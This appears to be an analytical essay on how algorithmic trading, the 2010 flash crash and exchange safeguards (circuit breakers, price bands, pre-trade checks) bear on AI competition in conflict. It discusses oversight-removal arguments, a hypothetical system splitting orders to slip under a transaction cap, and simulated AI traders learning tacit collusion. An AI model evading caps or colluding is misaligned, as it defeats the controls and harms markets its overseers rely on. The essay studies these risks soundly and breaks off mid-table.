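# What Algorithmic Trading Can and Cannot Show About Competition Among AI Systems in Cyber, Military and Political Conflict

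## The argument from trading, and how to test it

In algorithmic trading, computer programs choose, time and send orders to buy and sell in financial markets. A program takes in prices and other data, uses a model to compute whether a trade is worth making, and sends the order to an exchange without a person approving it. In high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, this cycle takes a small fraction of a second. The programs often compete with other programs for the same profit, and no other contest between machines has run for so long with so much money at stake.

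Writers on AI safety have drawn opposite lessons from algorithmic trading. Some take it as evidence that limited systems with limited goals are enough to compete. Others take it as a warning that machines act too fast for people to supervise, and that a fault or a bad interaction between programs can cause huge losses before anyone understands what went wrong. Both groups extend their lesson to hacking, war and politics, but that extension is doubtful. A market is a *bounded contest*, with fixed rules, a short list of permitted actions, an authority that enforces the rules, and a score both sides accept. War is an *open-ended contest*, in which the parties can invent new actions, there is no authority over them, and they may disagree about what counts as winning.

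### Services or agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford, sets out the reassuring view at length. An *AI service* here means a system that does a defined task on request and has no goals beyond it. A *general goal-directed agent* pursues broad, lasting goals across many kinds of task. The distinction depends on goals and has little to do with knowledge or skill. For example, a translation system may draw on vast knowledge of the world and still aim only to translate well.

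Drexler argues that armies and firms want systems for particular tasks, such as driving a car, disarming an opponent or proving a theorem, and that no such task needs every ability an AI system could have. Buyers will also need new abilities as new tasks appear, but developing AI systems is itself a task that AI services can do, so a general agent would add nothing. Drexler allows that curiosity may still lead people to build one, but holds that military and economic competition "do not in themselves call for such agents".

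The rest of the report is less confident than that line. Drexler sees no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects advanced services to make agents easier to build, and thinks people probably will build them unless others actively prevent it. The hard cases he mentions include adaptive systems that pursue an open-ended goal in the world, such as a money-maximizer.

In a later chapter, he expects machines to take control of missile guidance and financial trading, because an advantage in speed or quality will push competitors to let AI systems act directly, and whoever refuses may lose. Strategy is different because the stakes are higher, decisions are less urgent, and the criteria for a good choice may be ambiguous. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options, and the person gives up little by choosing among them.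 Slow deliberation is also compatible with fast action. American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades, provides for an immediate counterstrike.

So both sides of the dispute expect machines to make the fast decisions. They disagree about whether the slower decisions will follow.

McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI risk*, found the services picture more reassuring than the usual one of a single superintelligent agent, but doubted that it would be enough to avoid catastrophe. McCluskey considered a project to cure cancer in which people insist on breaking the work into narrow tasks they can check. The checks might delay a cure by hours or by months, and most people would accept that delay for safety. McCluskey could not think of a realistic case where such a delay would create a strong incentive to use a general agent instead.

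A commenter on the review offered high-speed stock trading as evidence for opaque, unsupervised AI with broad goals. The commenter wrote that programs already trade for profit faster than people can effectively supervise, and that such programs may have done harm in the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The discussion also covered armies. Military goals are harder to specify than the value of a portfolio, but planners could probably find reasonable *proxies* (measurable quantities that stand in for hard-to-measure goals), and they have a strong incentive to get ahead of a rival.

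The commenter's trading example shows that firms will run systems nobody can supervise trade by trade. It does not show that those systems have broad goals, since a program can make a million unsupervised trades without aiming at anything beyond the next one. The remark about proxies deserves more weight, because a trading firm can check its results in an account every evening, while an army in peacetime has no equivalent measure.

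### The cost of a human check

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes a more general case. A tool, in this essay, only calculates and advises, and people approve and carry out every action; an agent acts by itself. (This is a looser sense of "agent" than Drexler's. A trading program that sends its own orders is an agent in Gwern's sense and can still be a service in Drexler's, which accounts for some of the disagreement.)

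The economic half of the case rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose a person's check takes up a share *h* of the time for each decision, and engineers make everything else *k* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*, however large *k* becomes. In Gwern's example the person accounts for half of the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. Less generous numbers make the point more starkly. If the program needs one millisecond and the person two seconds, the person accounts for 99.95 per cent of the delay, and removing the check makes the system about 2,000 times as fast.

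Trading at this speed risks large, sudden losses. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising because no profitable trading firm can put many people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, firms struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

The essay gives other examples of the same pressure. The US Air Force has had trouble hiring and keeping enough people to oversee its drones, and there are signs that the workload is leading overseers to approve decisions with little scrutiny. The process went further in "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later they mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human partner made a mistake, sometimes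 a slip of the mouse.

That history matters for the idea of a leader choosing from a menu of excellent options, because the leader's choice helps only while it is better than the one the machine would make. In chess everybody agrees on what a win is, so a strong enough program eventually chooses better every time. Human judgement may remain useful for longer in strategy because the criteria for success are unsettled, which is one of Drexler's reasons for expecting people to keep control of it. But this holds only as long as leaders under pressure don't adopt a proxy for success and tell the machine to maximise it.

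Gwern also argues that a system that can act will be more capable, because it can choose which data to collect and how long to spend on a problem, and so learns more from less data. The essay includes a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can imitate a tool by declining to act, so its options *B* include all the tool's options *A*, and the best payoff (what a competitor gains or loses from an outcome) in *B* is at least as high as the best in *A*. The proof assumes, as the essay notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also assumes that the payoff being maximised is the one the owner cares about. If the system maximises a proxy instead, having more options gives it more ways to do well on the proxy and badly on the owner's goal.

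Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to persist because customers want "a money pump spitting cash at us", not stock tips. A critic sympathetic to Drexler did not want anything like a human-level AI to choose the money pump, writing that it probably would not distinguish one that will fail gracefully from one that will blow up like Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. The critic admitted that, with less experience, he or she would probably have chosen a dangerous one too. The critic also doubted that fast trading needs long-range goals. A firm can finish all the learning and make the strategic decisions before it switches the program on. It can also build a program that aims only to get the next number right, regardless of what the numbers stand for. Neither precaution slows trades,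 so Amdahl's law gives no reason to drop them.

### Whether trading is a special case

The most useful exchange on this question was on an online forum, between a high-frequency trading practitioner and another reader of these arguments. The practitioner wrote that there is a wide range of systems between one that only gives advice and one that is fully autonomous, and a further range between full autonomy and a system that optimises the whole world for one goal. Trading firms run some of the most autonomous AI systems in use, though not very sophisticated ones, and allow them very few kinds of action. The practitioner hoped to make systems in other fields safe in the same way, by restricting their *action space*, the set of things a system can do at each step. The other reader suspected that trading was a special case, because a trading firm can automate everything with narrow systems, while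 people may be unable to specify the constraints well enough for a more complicated job such as management.

An argument about Knight Capital ran into the same difficulty. One side held that firms watch their trading systems carefully and run separate risk controls. It added that in most such systems the sophisticated component only forecasts prices, without representing trades or dollars, and simple code turns the forecasts into orders. The other side suggested that a cleverer system would get around a cap on transaction size by splitting a transaction in two, each part just under the cap. The first side replied that people would notice and correct this because somebody looks at the trades. That reply relies on the reviewer rather than the cap. Reviewing trades afterward doesn't slow trading, so Gwern's argument doesn't rule it out, but the review may come too late for a loss that builds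 up in under an hour.

One forum poster offered trading as a more realistic illustration of AI risk than the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary system that turns everything into paperclips because that is its only goal. The poster argued that policy makers would need an application that was both likely to use the most advanced AI and especially prone to failure, and that trading stood out. Critics replied that the fastest trading leaves no time for heavy machine learning, and that in slower trading a system must compete with some of the best human forecasters. A defender pointed out that a slower machine learning system could work in the background, tuning the fast programs or even designing them from scratch.

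An objection that is harder to answer is that the largest profits come from starting a company around a world-changing product, which a trading program cannot do. If that is right, the narrow range of actions that keeps trading systems safe also makes them poor evidence about what a more ambitious system would do with more freedom. Another sceptic could not see how a trading system would ever change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The reply was that a trading firm indifferent to safety might find further AI research profitable at every step, right up to a catastrophe.

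### Five lessons and four conditions

Five lessons come out of these arguments. All of them are hypotheses, including the ones that sound like common sense.

1. Narrow systems are enough to compete. A firm that wants to hold its own does not need a general goal-directed agent.
2. People can leave single decisions to machines and still set the limits. This is Drexler's division between tactics and strategy. Evans, in *AI Corporation*, a set of slides on a company run largely by AI, likewise treats human oversight of key decisions as the crucial question, and human involvement in the rest as secondary. Opponents reply that a manager who wants to keep up with a faster system must give it more abstract goals over longer and longer spans.
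3. Systems that are safe alone can fail together. In a falling market the first to sell gets the best price, so each program has a reason to sell before the others do. There is a quieter version too: Goldstein (2026) describes simulated traders that learned to compete less aggressively with one another, which raised their profits and harmed the market.
4. A halt from outside contains the damage. Exchanges use *circuit breakers*, rules that pause trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast.
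5. Hard limits work. A *hard limit* is a cap on losses, positions or actions, enforced by software outside the system that makes the decisions.

Trading happens under four conditions, and any of these lessons might depend on one or more of them. The first is that the rules are fixed. An exchange publishes what counts as a valid order and how it matches buyers with sellers, so a program tested last month operates under much the same rules today.

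The action space is also narrow, since a program can only buy, sell or cancel, at some price and in some quantity. Limiting a program's actions in this way can make it much safer. For example, a chess program that considers only legal moves plays far better than any person and never tries to hack the tournament computer.

Markets have a *referee*, a body with the power to halt a contest, punish players or reverse results. Hostile states have to rely on deterrence instead. Drexler has argued that an attempt at world domination would be unattractive because others could stop and punish it. One critic replied that lesser aggression may be hard to define, which would make it unclear what to punish.

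Finally, traders have measurable payoffs. According to Evans, an AI system needs a quantity to maximise, which should be numerical, easy to measure and updated on short timescales. Investment returns fit this description well. *Book Review* (2019), an essay on Drexler's report, argues that AI services will do better at objective criteria, such as a company's profit, than at vague ones, such as its social responsibility. The essay *What failure looks like* similarly argues that machine learning improves people's ability to "get what we can measure". This is less of a problem for a trading firm than for most organisations, because what it can measure is close to what it wants. The match is still imperfect, since a strategy can show steady gains for years while carrying a hidden risk of ruin.

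### A test for the analogy

An inference from trading to war is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form. A source domain *S* resembles a target domain *T* in some known ways, and *S* has another feature *Q*, so *T* plausibly has *Q* or something like it. Here *S* is trading, *T* might be cyber conflict, and *Q* is one of the five lessons.

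Many bad arguments have this form, and counting similarities does not identify them. One of the encyclopedia's examples, from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, compares swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as" and "is congruent with" obey the same logical rules, but the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups gives no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. An extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of life on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars. Speed has a similar effect in arguments from trading. A battle that moved as fast as a market would resemble a market more, but people would have less chance of stopping it.

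In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed laying out an analogy as a table with a column for each domain. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, and vertical relations connect features within a column. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also required that the domains have observable similarities and no known difference in the essential properties and causal relations of the source, the domain being reasoned from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these requirements are too strict in places. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Which differences are essential also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

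Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) also starts from the vertical relations. A good analogical argument requires a clearly stated connection, within the source, between the features it shares with the target and the feature being projected onto the target. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and that no critical difference would prevent it.

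Applied to trading, this gives a two-step test. The first step is to identify what makes a lesson true in trading. The second is to check whether that cause is present in the other contest and whether anything there would block it. The table gives a plausible cause for each lesson, though later evidence may correct these.

| Lesson | Likely cause in trading | Question for another contest |
|---|---|---|
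| Narrow systems are enough to compete | Few permitted actions, and a profit figure that arrives quickly | Can a rival win with a move the system cannot make or foresee? |
| People can still set the limits | Strategy changes slowly even though orders go out fast | Do the large decisions leave time to think? |
| Systems safe alone can fail together | Programs react to one another, often to the same signals, faster than people can follow | Do the systems respond to each other at such speed? |
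| An outside halt contains the damage | One authority controls the channel that every trader must use | Can anyone stop all sides at once? |
| Hard limits work | Harm shows up in quantities that software can count before an order leaves | Can software recognise the harmful action in advance? |

Unlike the reassurances, the warning about joint failure does not depend on any of the four conditions, so it may apply more widely.

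A lesson that passes the test is only plausible enough to investigate. If it fails, trading gives no reason to believe it, though it might still be true of the other contest for different reasons. The philosopher John Norton doubts that general rules for analogy exist, and holds that local facts about the target must support each inference. The second step of the test is compatible with his view, because it can be answered only with facts about armies, networks or elections.

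Circuit breakers, which halt trading from outside, work because every order passes through the exchange, which can refuse all orders at once. No trader loses ground to a rival by stopping, and people get time to find out what went wrong. If two countries' automated drones began firing at each other over a border, there would be no shared channel for stopping both sides. Each commander could recall only one side's drones, and whoever did so first would risk losing them or the territory. The success of circuit breakers is therefore no evidence that a pause would end the fighting. A tournament between two automated hacking systems on the organisers' own computers is a closer match. Hacking is less like trading than it looks and takes different skills, but the success of circuit breakers is still evidence that a pause would work there, because the organisers can cut off both systems at once.

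## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the exchange rules that contained it

An exchange can stop every trader at once because all their orders go onto a list it keeps, called the *order book*. An order gives a quantity and usually the worst price the trader will accept. If a new order matches one already on the book, the exchange's software makes a trade. Otherwise it waits until a match arrives or the trader withdraws it. A trading program can do little except place, change and cancel orders.

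Most exchanges fill better-priced orders first and, at the same price, earlier orders first. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues describe this rule in *The Flash Crash* as it works at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the 2010 crash began. Everyone can see the quantities on offer at the ten nearest price levels on each side, but not who placed the orders.

Suppose four traders are waiting to buy a stock.

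| Buyer | Shares wanted | Highest price | Order arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 300 | $100.00 | 10:00:01 |
| X | 200 | $100.00 | 10:00:02 |
| Y | 400 | $99.99 | 10:00:00 |
| Z | 100 | $60.00 | 9:30:00 |

Someone now offers 400 shares for at least $99.98 each. W and X come first because they will pay more, although Z and Y have waited longest. W comes before X because W's order arrived a second earlier. W buys 300 shares and X buys 100, all at $100.00. X still wants another 100.

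A second seller wants to sell 600 shares immediately and sets no minimum price. (This is a *market order*; an order with a price attached is a *limit order*.) X takes 100 shares at $100.00, Y takes 400 at $99.99, and Z takes the last 100 at $60. The latest price of the stock is 40 per cent lower, though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

Profit gives traders a running score. If the first seller had bought those 400 shares at $99.98, the trade made two cents a share, or $8, and the seller's software could record that at once. Traders who still hold shares usually value them at the latest price, so their score changes with every trade. After the sale at $60, the owner of 1,000 shares appears to have lost almost $40,000. The loss may vanish a second later, but other programs can react before it does. A bad price can cause more selling because many investors leave *stop-loss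 orders* with their brokers, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level.

### Thirteen minutes of selling

On 6 May 2010 American markets were already falling, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Much of what follows comes from a report that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published that autumn. Kirilenko and colleagues quote it at length.

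The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale of this size before, using a mixture of programs and manual trading that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about twenty minutes this time.

Tying sales to volume can speed up selling without any rise in demand, because trades between other programs count as volume too. This weakens the rule's apparent safeguard, which is that a seller who is a small part of a busy market should not move it much. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be 2,700. If fast traders then passed contracts among themselves and doubled the volume to 60,000, the target would rise to 5,400, although nobody had become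 more willing to own the contracts.

High-frequency traders were among those who bought the contracts at first, but these firms make money by holding a position briefly, and they soon wanted to sell again. In the fourteen seconds before trading stopped, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Trading was heavy even though almost none of the contracts being sold had gone to buyers who would keep them.

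Kirilenko and colleagues measured how little these traders could absorb. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they behaved. Sixteen were high-frequency traders, which accounted for about a third of the volume on the three days before the crash. The fund company was selling 75,000 contracts, but these sixteen together never held more than about 4,000, and the slower intermediaries, classed in the study as market makers, never held more than 1,500.

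By 2:45:28 p.m. buy orders on the book totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The E-mini had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At that moment the CME's software detected that the next stop-loss orders might push the price outside a preset range of six index points either way, and it paused trading for five seconds.

During the pause, traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. It then reopened trading with an auction that set a single starting price from the waiting orders. The price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 p.m. it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

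Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong. The pause seems to have worked by breaking the chain of programs reacting to one another and letting buyers' orders build up, which could happen only if somebody wanted to buy. The timing, to the second, is strong evidence that the pause helped, but this is one case and prices might have turned anyway.

The pause covered one contract on one exchange, and individual shares kept falling. Some traders had bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the stock market, where many firms had stopped quoting realistic prices. Some orders were filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices such as one cent or $100,000 that market makers had posted without expecting to trade at them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60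 per cent away from those at 2:40. The sale to Z at $60 in the example was 40 per cent below the previous price, so it would not have counted among them.

### What caused it

The regulators' staff put the fund company's sale at the start of the chain of events, but their own account complicates this. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 or so afterwards, while the price was recovering. The order was evidently not enough to crash the market without an existing shortage of buyers.

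CME Group, the exchange's owner, pointed out that futures prices usually move slightly before share prices because traders react to news there first. If so, the E-mini's earlier fall doesn't show that selling in the E-mini caused the wider crash. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Easley and co-authors, who found abnormal levels of "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the sale. This is a measure of how likely intermediaries are to be trading with better-informed traders. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken, which would have kept buyers in one market from supporting the other.

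Analysts disagreed even about how the fund company's program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never sent orders that could trade immediately and only posted offers for others to accept. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

High-frequency traders were most often suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders behaved differently during it by comparing second-by-second changes in the price with changes in the number of contracts they held. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, while market makers tended to do the opposite. The high-frequency traders' pattern did not change during the crash, but the market makers' did. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts,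 and the price fell further.

This finding shows that the fast traders did not malfunction, but not that they were harmless. Programs that follow a falling price for a few seconds may do little damage when plenty of buyers are waiting, and much more when there are almost none. The study does not separate cause from effect, because prices and traders' holdings influence each other. But it supports the idea that systems that are safe alone can fail together, since the crash did not require any fast trader to behave unusually.

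Kirilenko and colleagues could see only completed trades. This limits what their data can show about the last explanation to be proposed, which depends on orders that were never meant to be filled.

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of *spoofing*, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them. His software kept several large sell orders a little above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded. Other programs used the order book to predict price movements, and his orders made it look as if many traders wanted to sell. According to the CFTC, his orders on 6 May were worth about $170 million to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders on the book. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and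 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020.

Sarao's orders are weak as a complete explanation of the crash. He used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and on 6 May he switched his program off a few minutes before the price reached its lowest point. The CFTC's narrower claim, that he contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers that was one of the conditions for the crash, seems reasonable. Most of these accounts are compatible, and the dispute is mainly about how much each factor contributed.

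Sarao's case also qualifies the description of trading as a bounded contest. He used only the permitted messages to place, change and cancel orders. Limiting traders to these actions did not prevent deception, because the offence depended on his intent, which the exchange's software could not detect. Congress explicitly banned spoofing two months after the crash, and prosecutors took almost five years to charge him.

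### Halting the whole market

American stock markets already had a circuit breaker in 2010, but it did not trigger on 6 May because it required the Dow Jones index to fall 10 per cent, and the Dow was down about 9 per cent at its worst. The SEC revised the circuit breaker in 2012 and also approved a new system for single stocks, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*.

The halts now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent before that time stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. The index fell more than 8 per cent at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so the present rule would have halted the market that afternoon.

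Stock, options and futures exchanges coordinate these halts, according to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Coordination is necessary because a halt on one exchange would send sellers to another, and a halt in shares alone would send them to futures. The halts also require an index that everybody accepts and a regulator that can punish any venue that keeps trading.

Exchanges used the 7 per cent halt four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On one of those days, 16 March, the index still closed about 12 per cent down. A fifteen-minute halt gives buyers time to return if prices have fallen for no good reason, but it can't do much when the fall is justified.

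### Price bands on single stocks

The worst prices in the 2010 crash were in individual stocks and funds, where a market-wide halt might come late or not at all. *Limit up-limit down* (LULD) sets a moving range of permitted prices for each stock. Representatives of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body run it through the LULD Operating Committee.

For a large company's stock that closed above $3 the day before, the band is 5 per cent on either side of a reference price, which is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. If the reference price is $100, the stock can trade only from $95 to $105. For most smaller companies the band is 10 per cent, so the limits would be $90 and $110.

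Suppose selling drives the $100 stock down until the lowest offer is $95, and nobody on the book will pay that much. The stock enters a *limit state*, which ends if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at $95 or the sellers cancel. Otherwise, the exchange where the stock is listed declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend, and trading stops on all other venues too. A stub quote of one cent is harmless under this system because no trade can take place that far outside the band.

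The band moves with the market, but slowly. If the stock trades lower without getting stuck at $95, and its five-minute average drops to $97, the new band runs from $92.15 to $101.85. The software changes the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1 per cent, and each reference price stays in place for at least 30 seconds. These rules therefore allow a stock to lose half its value in a day, but not in one second. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands for large companies double, to $90 and $110 for a $100 stock, because prices often move more near the close.

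The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 limit states during the year. About one in nine led to a pause, and the rest cleared within 15 seconds. The 10,763 pauses averaged about 43 per trading day, and most were in the stocks of smaller companies. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands. The mechanism is in constant use, but the figures don't show how many of those price moves would have turned into crashes without it. Researchers can explore that question only with simulated markets.

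These rules depend on every venue using the same price. Two data processors collect trades from every American stock exchange, then compute and publish the price bands, and each venue must have procedures to prevent trades outside them. If venues used different figures for the latest price, their limits would also differ, and a program could sell wherever the limit was lowest.

### Checks before an order leaves

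Trading halts and price bands act on prices after traders have sent their orders. The SEC's market access rule (rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, applies before orders reach the exchange. A trader who isn't a member of an exchange has to go through a broker who is. Some brokers had let fast customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name without checking them, and the rule ended that practice.

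Brokers must now run software that refuses an order if it would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the broker past a limit on its own capital. The software must also refuse orders that look like mistakes in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks directly rather than leave them to the customer. A firm that trades on an exchange with its own money must run the same checks on itself. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 shows why the quality of these checks matters. The rule was already in force, and the SEC later found that Knight's controls fell short of it.

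This is a hard limit in the sense used earlier, and it partly addresses the worry that a clever system could split one large order into two small ones. If a broker caps only single orders, at $1 million, a program can send twenty orders of $900,000 each. If the broker also caps the customer's total exposure at $10 million, it will refuse the twelfth order, which would bring the total to $10.8 million.

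A pre-trade check works only if software can measure an order's potential harm in advance, here in dollars, shares and distance from the current price. It also depends on every trader going through a gatekeeper against whom the law can be enforced.

The rule would probably not have prevented the flash crash. It applies to securities but not futures, and even a similar check on futures would probably not have stopped the fund company, which could afford the trade and was hedging shares it owned. The high-frequency traders held only small positions throughout. Each firm's limits protect that firm and its broker, but a crash can develop while every firm stays within its limits.

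### Cancelling trades

After the markets closed on 6 May, stock exchange officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60 per cent or more away from the last price at or before 2:40, according to an early SEC account. That account put the number of securities involved at 286, which the final staff report raised to 326.

The exchanges had rules allowing them to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but they chose the 60 per cent threshold after they had seen the trades. If a stock stood at $100 at 2:40, someone who sold at $39 got the shares back, while someone who sold at $41 did not and lost $59 a share. Not knowing which trades would be cancelled could also do harm during a crash. A firm that buys at $39 and sells at $80 a minute later helps steady the price. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold shares it no longer owns and may have to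 replace them at $100. Some firms told the regulators' staff that this risk was one reason they had stopped trading.

Price bands have removed much of the need to cancel trades. Since the exchanges revised their rules in 2022, a daytime trade inside the bands generally stands, and the exchanges cancel trades mostly when the bands did not apply or an exchange's systems failed to enforce them. This is an improvement because traders know the limits before they trade.

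An exchange can cancel a trade because the trade is an entry in a record. The exchange knows who bought and who sold, the money and shares usually don't change hands until at least the next day, and both sides have accepted the exchange's rules. Traders whose profitable trades are cancelled may still fight the decision, as they did when the London Metal Exchange cancelled nickel trades in 2022.

### When the halts got in the way

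On Monday 24 August 2015, after share prices had dropped in China, American stocks opened sharply lower. Between 9:30 and 9:45 a.m., more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 touched prices at least 10 per cent below Friday's close, according to an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index fell only about 5 per cent at its lowest, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide halt. The price bands set off 1,278 halts in 471 securities, so many securities stopped, reopened and stopped again.

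About 85 per cent of that day's halts were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), according to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. An ETF owns a basket of stocks, and its own shares trade all day like a stock. Some ETFs traded far below the value of the stocks they owned.

Traders normally close that gap. If the stocks in a fund are worth $100 per fund share and the fund share costs $90, they buy the fund, sell the stocks and keep the difference, which pushes the two prices back together. That morning they often couldn't do this. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that nearly half of the stocks that ETFs held had not begun trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of the exchange's safeguards against a sell-off. Traders could not tell what those funds were worth, or sell the stocks to hedge,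 so many stayed out. The funds fell until they hit their price bands and paused. When trading in them resumed, some of the underlying stocks were still closed or had paused too.

Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because the article also notes extreme swings in a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, whose stocks are listed on a different exchange. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) cited another cause, which was that exchanges were inconsistent in when and how they responded.

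The five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010 worked well because the whole market for that contract was in one place and stopped and restarted together. In 2015, by contrast, the exchanges halted hundreds of securities separately, although the price of each fund depended on the prices of the stocks inside it. The safeguards mostly worked as intended, but together they kept away the traders who would normally have corrected the prices, which suggests that safeguards can fail in combination.

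The bands also slowed the recovery. A band blocks bad prices only if its reference price is roughly right. When a fund worth $100 had just traded at $70, the band was set around $70, and buyers who wanted to pay $90 could not because that price was above the upper limit.

The exchanges later agreed on common procedures for reopening a stock after a pause. They also stopped doubling the price bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, as the 2015 rules had done. A $100 stock in a large company now has limits of $95 and $105 at the opening, compared with $90 and $110 in August 2015.

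### Trading at night

Longer trading hours have brought back the same problem. NYSE, Nasdaq and three other exchange operators plan to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on Sunday 6 December 2026 (Graham 2026, *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday*). Fewer people trade at night, so the order book is thinner and a single large order can move a price further.

The daytime bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved a simpler version for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The listing exchange takes two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 per cent below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above the higher. If a stock closed at $100 and last traded at $104, it can trade overnight between $80 and $124.80.

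These limits stay fixed all night, and reaching one doesn't trigger a pause. *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026) reports that participants at a roundtable warned that such a restriction could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values. If a company announces at 10 p.m. that its main product has failed, and its stock is now worth $50, no one can trade it below the $80 limit. The listing exchange may then halt the stock, but someone has to decide to do it, and the stock stays closed for the rest of the session.

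The exchanges describe the arrangement as temporary and will use data from the first months to design a permanent one. Cancelling trades remains a backstop, and Nasdaq will rely on its rules for clearly erroneous trades at night as well, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). The night bands end at 4 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to company announcements, many of which come out early in the morning. Neither set of bands applies between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m.

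## Learning traders in simulated markets

Price bands, halts and pre-trade checks limit the prices and sizes at which a program can trade, but not how it chooses among the orders they allow. Older trading programs follow rules that people wrote, while newer ones can learn a strategy by trial and error or get each decision from a language model. The newer programs have the same few actions as the older ones, so they are a good test of whether limiting a program's actions keeps its strategy simple.

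That test is hard to run on real markets because outsiders don't know which firms use which programs. Researchers therefore build simulated markets and put the programs in them.

### Two traders who know the value

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which each period has a new asset that expires when the period ends. The asset's final value varies around a known average. Two speculators know this value in advance and profit from the gap between it and the price. *Noise traders* buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more the further the price falls below the average value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, without knowing who sent which.

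A speculator's only action is to pick one of 15 order sizes. It can't cancel an order, start a rumour or send the other speculator a message.

When the asset is worth more than the price, both speculators want to buy, but their buying raises the price and shrinks the profit on each unit. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than the average, the price starts at the average, and each unit the speculators buy raises the price by $1. The table gives one speculator's profit.

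| | The other buys 3 units | The other buys 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy 3 units** | $18 | $15 |
| **Buy 4 units** | $20 | $16 |

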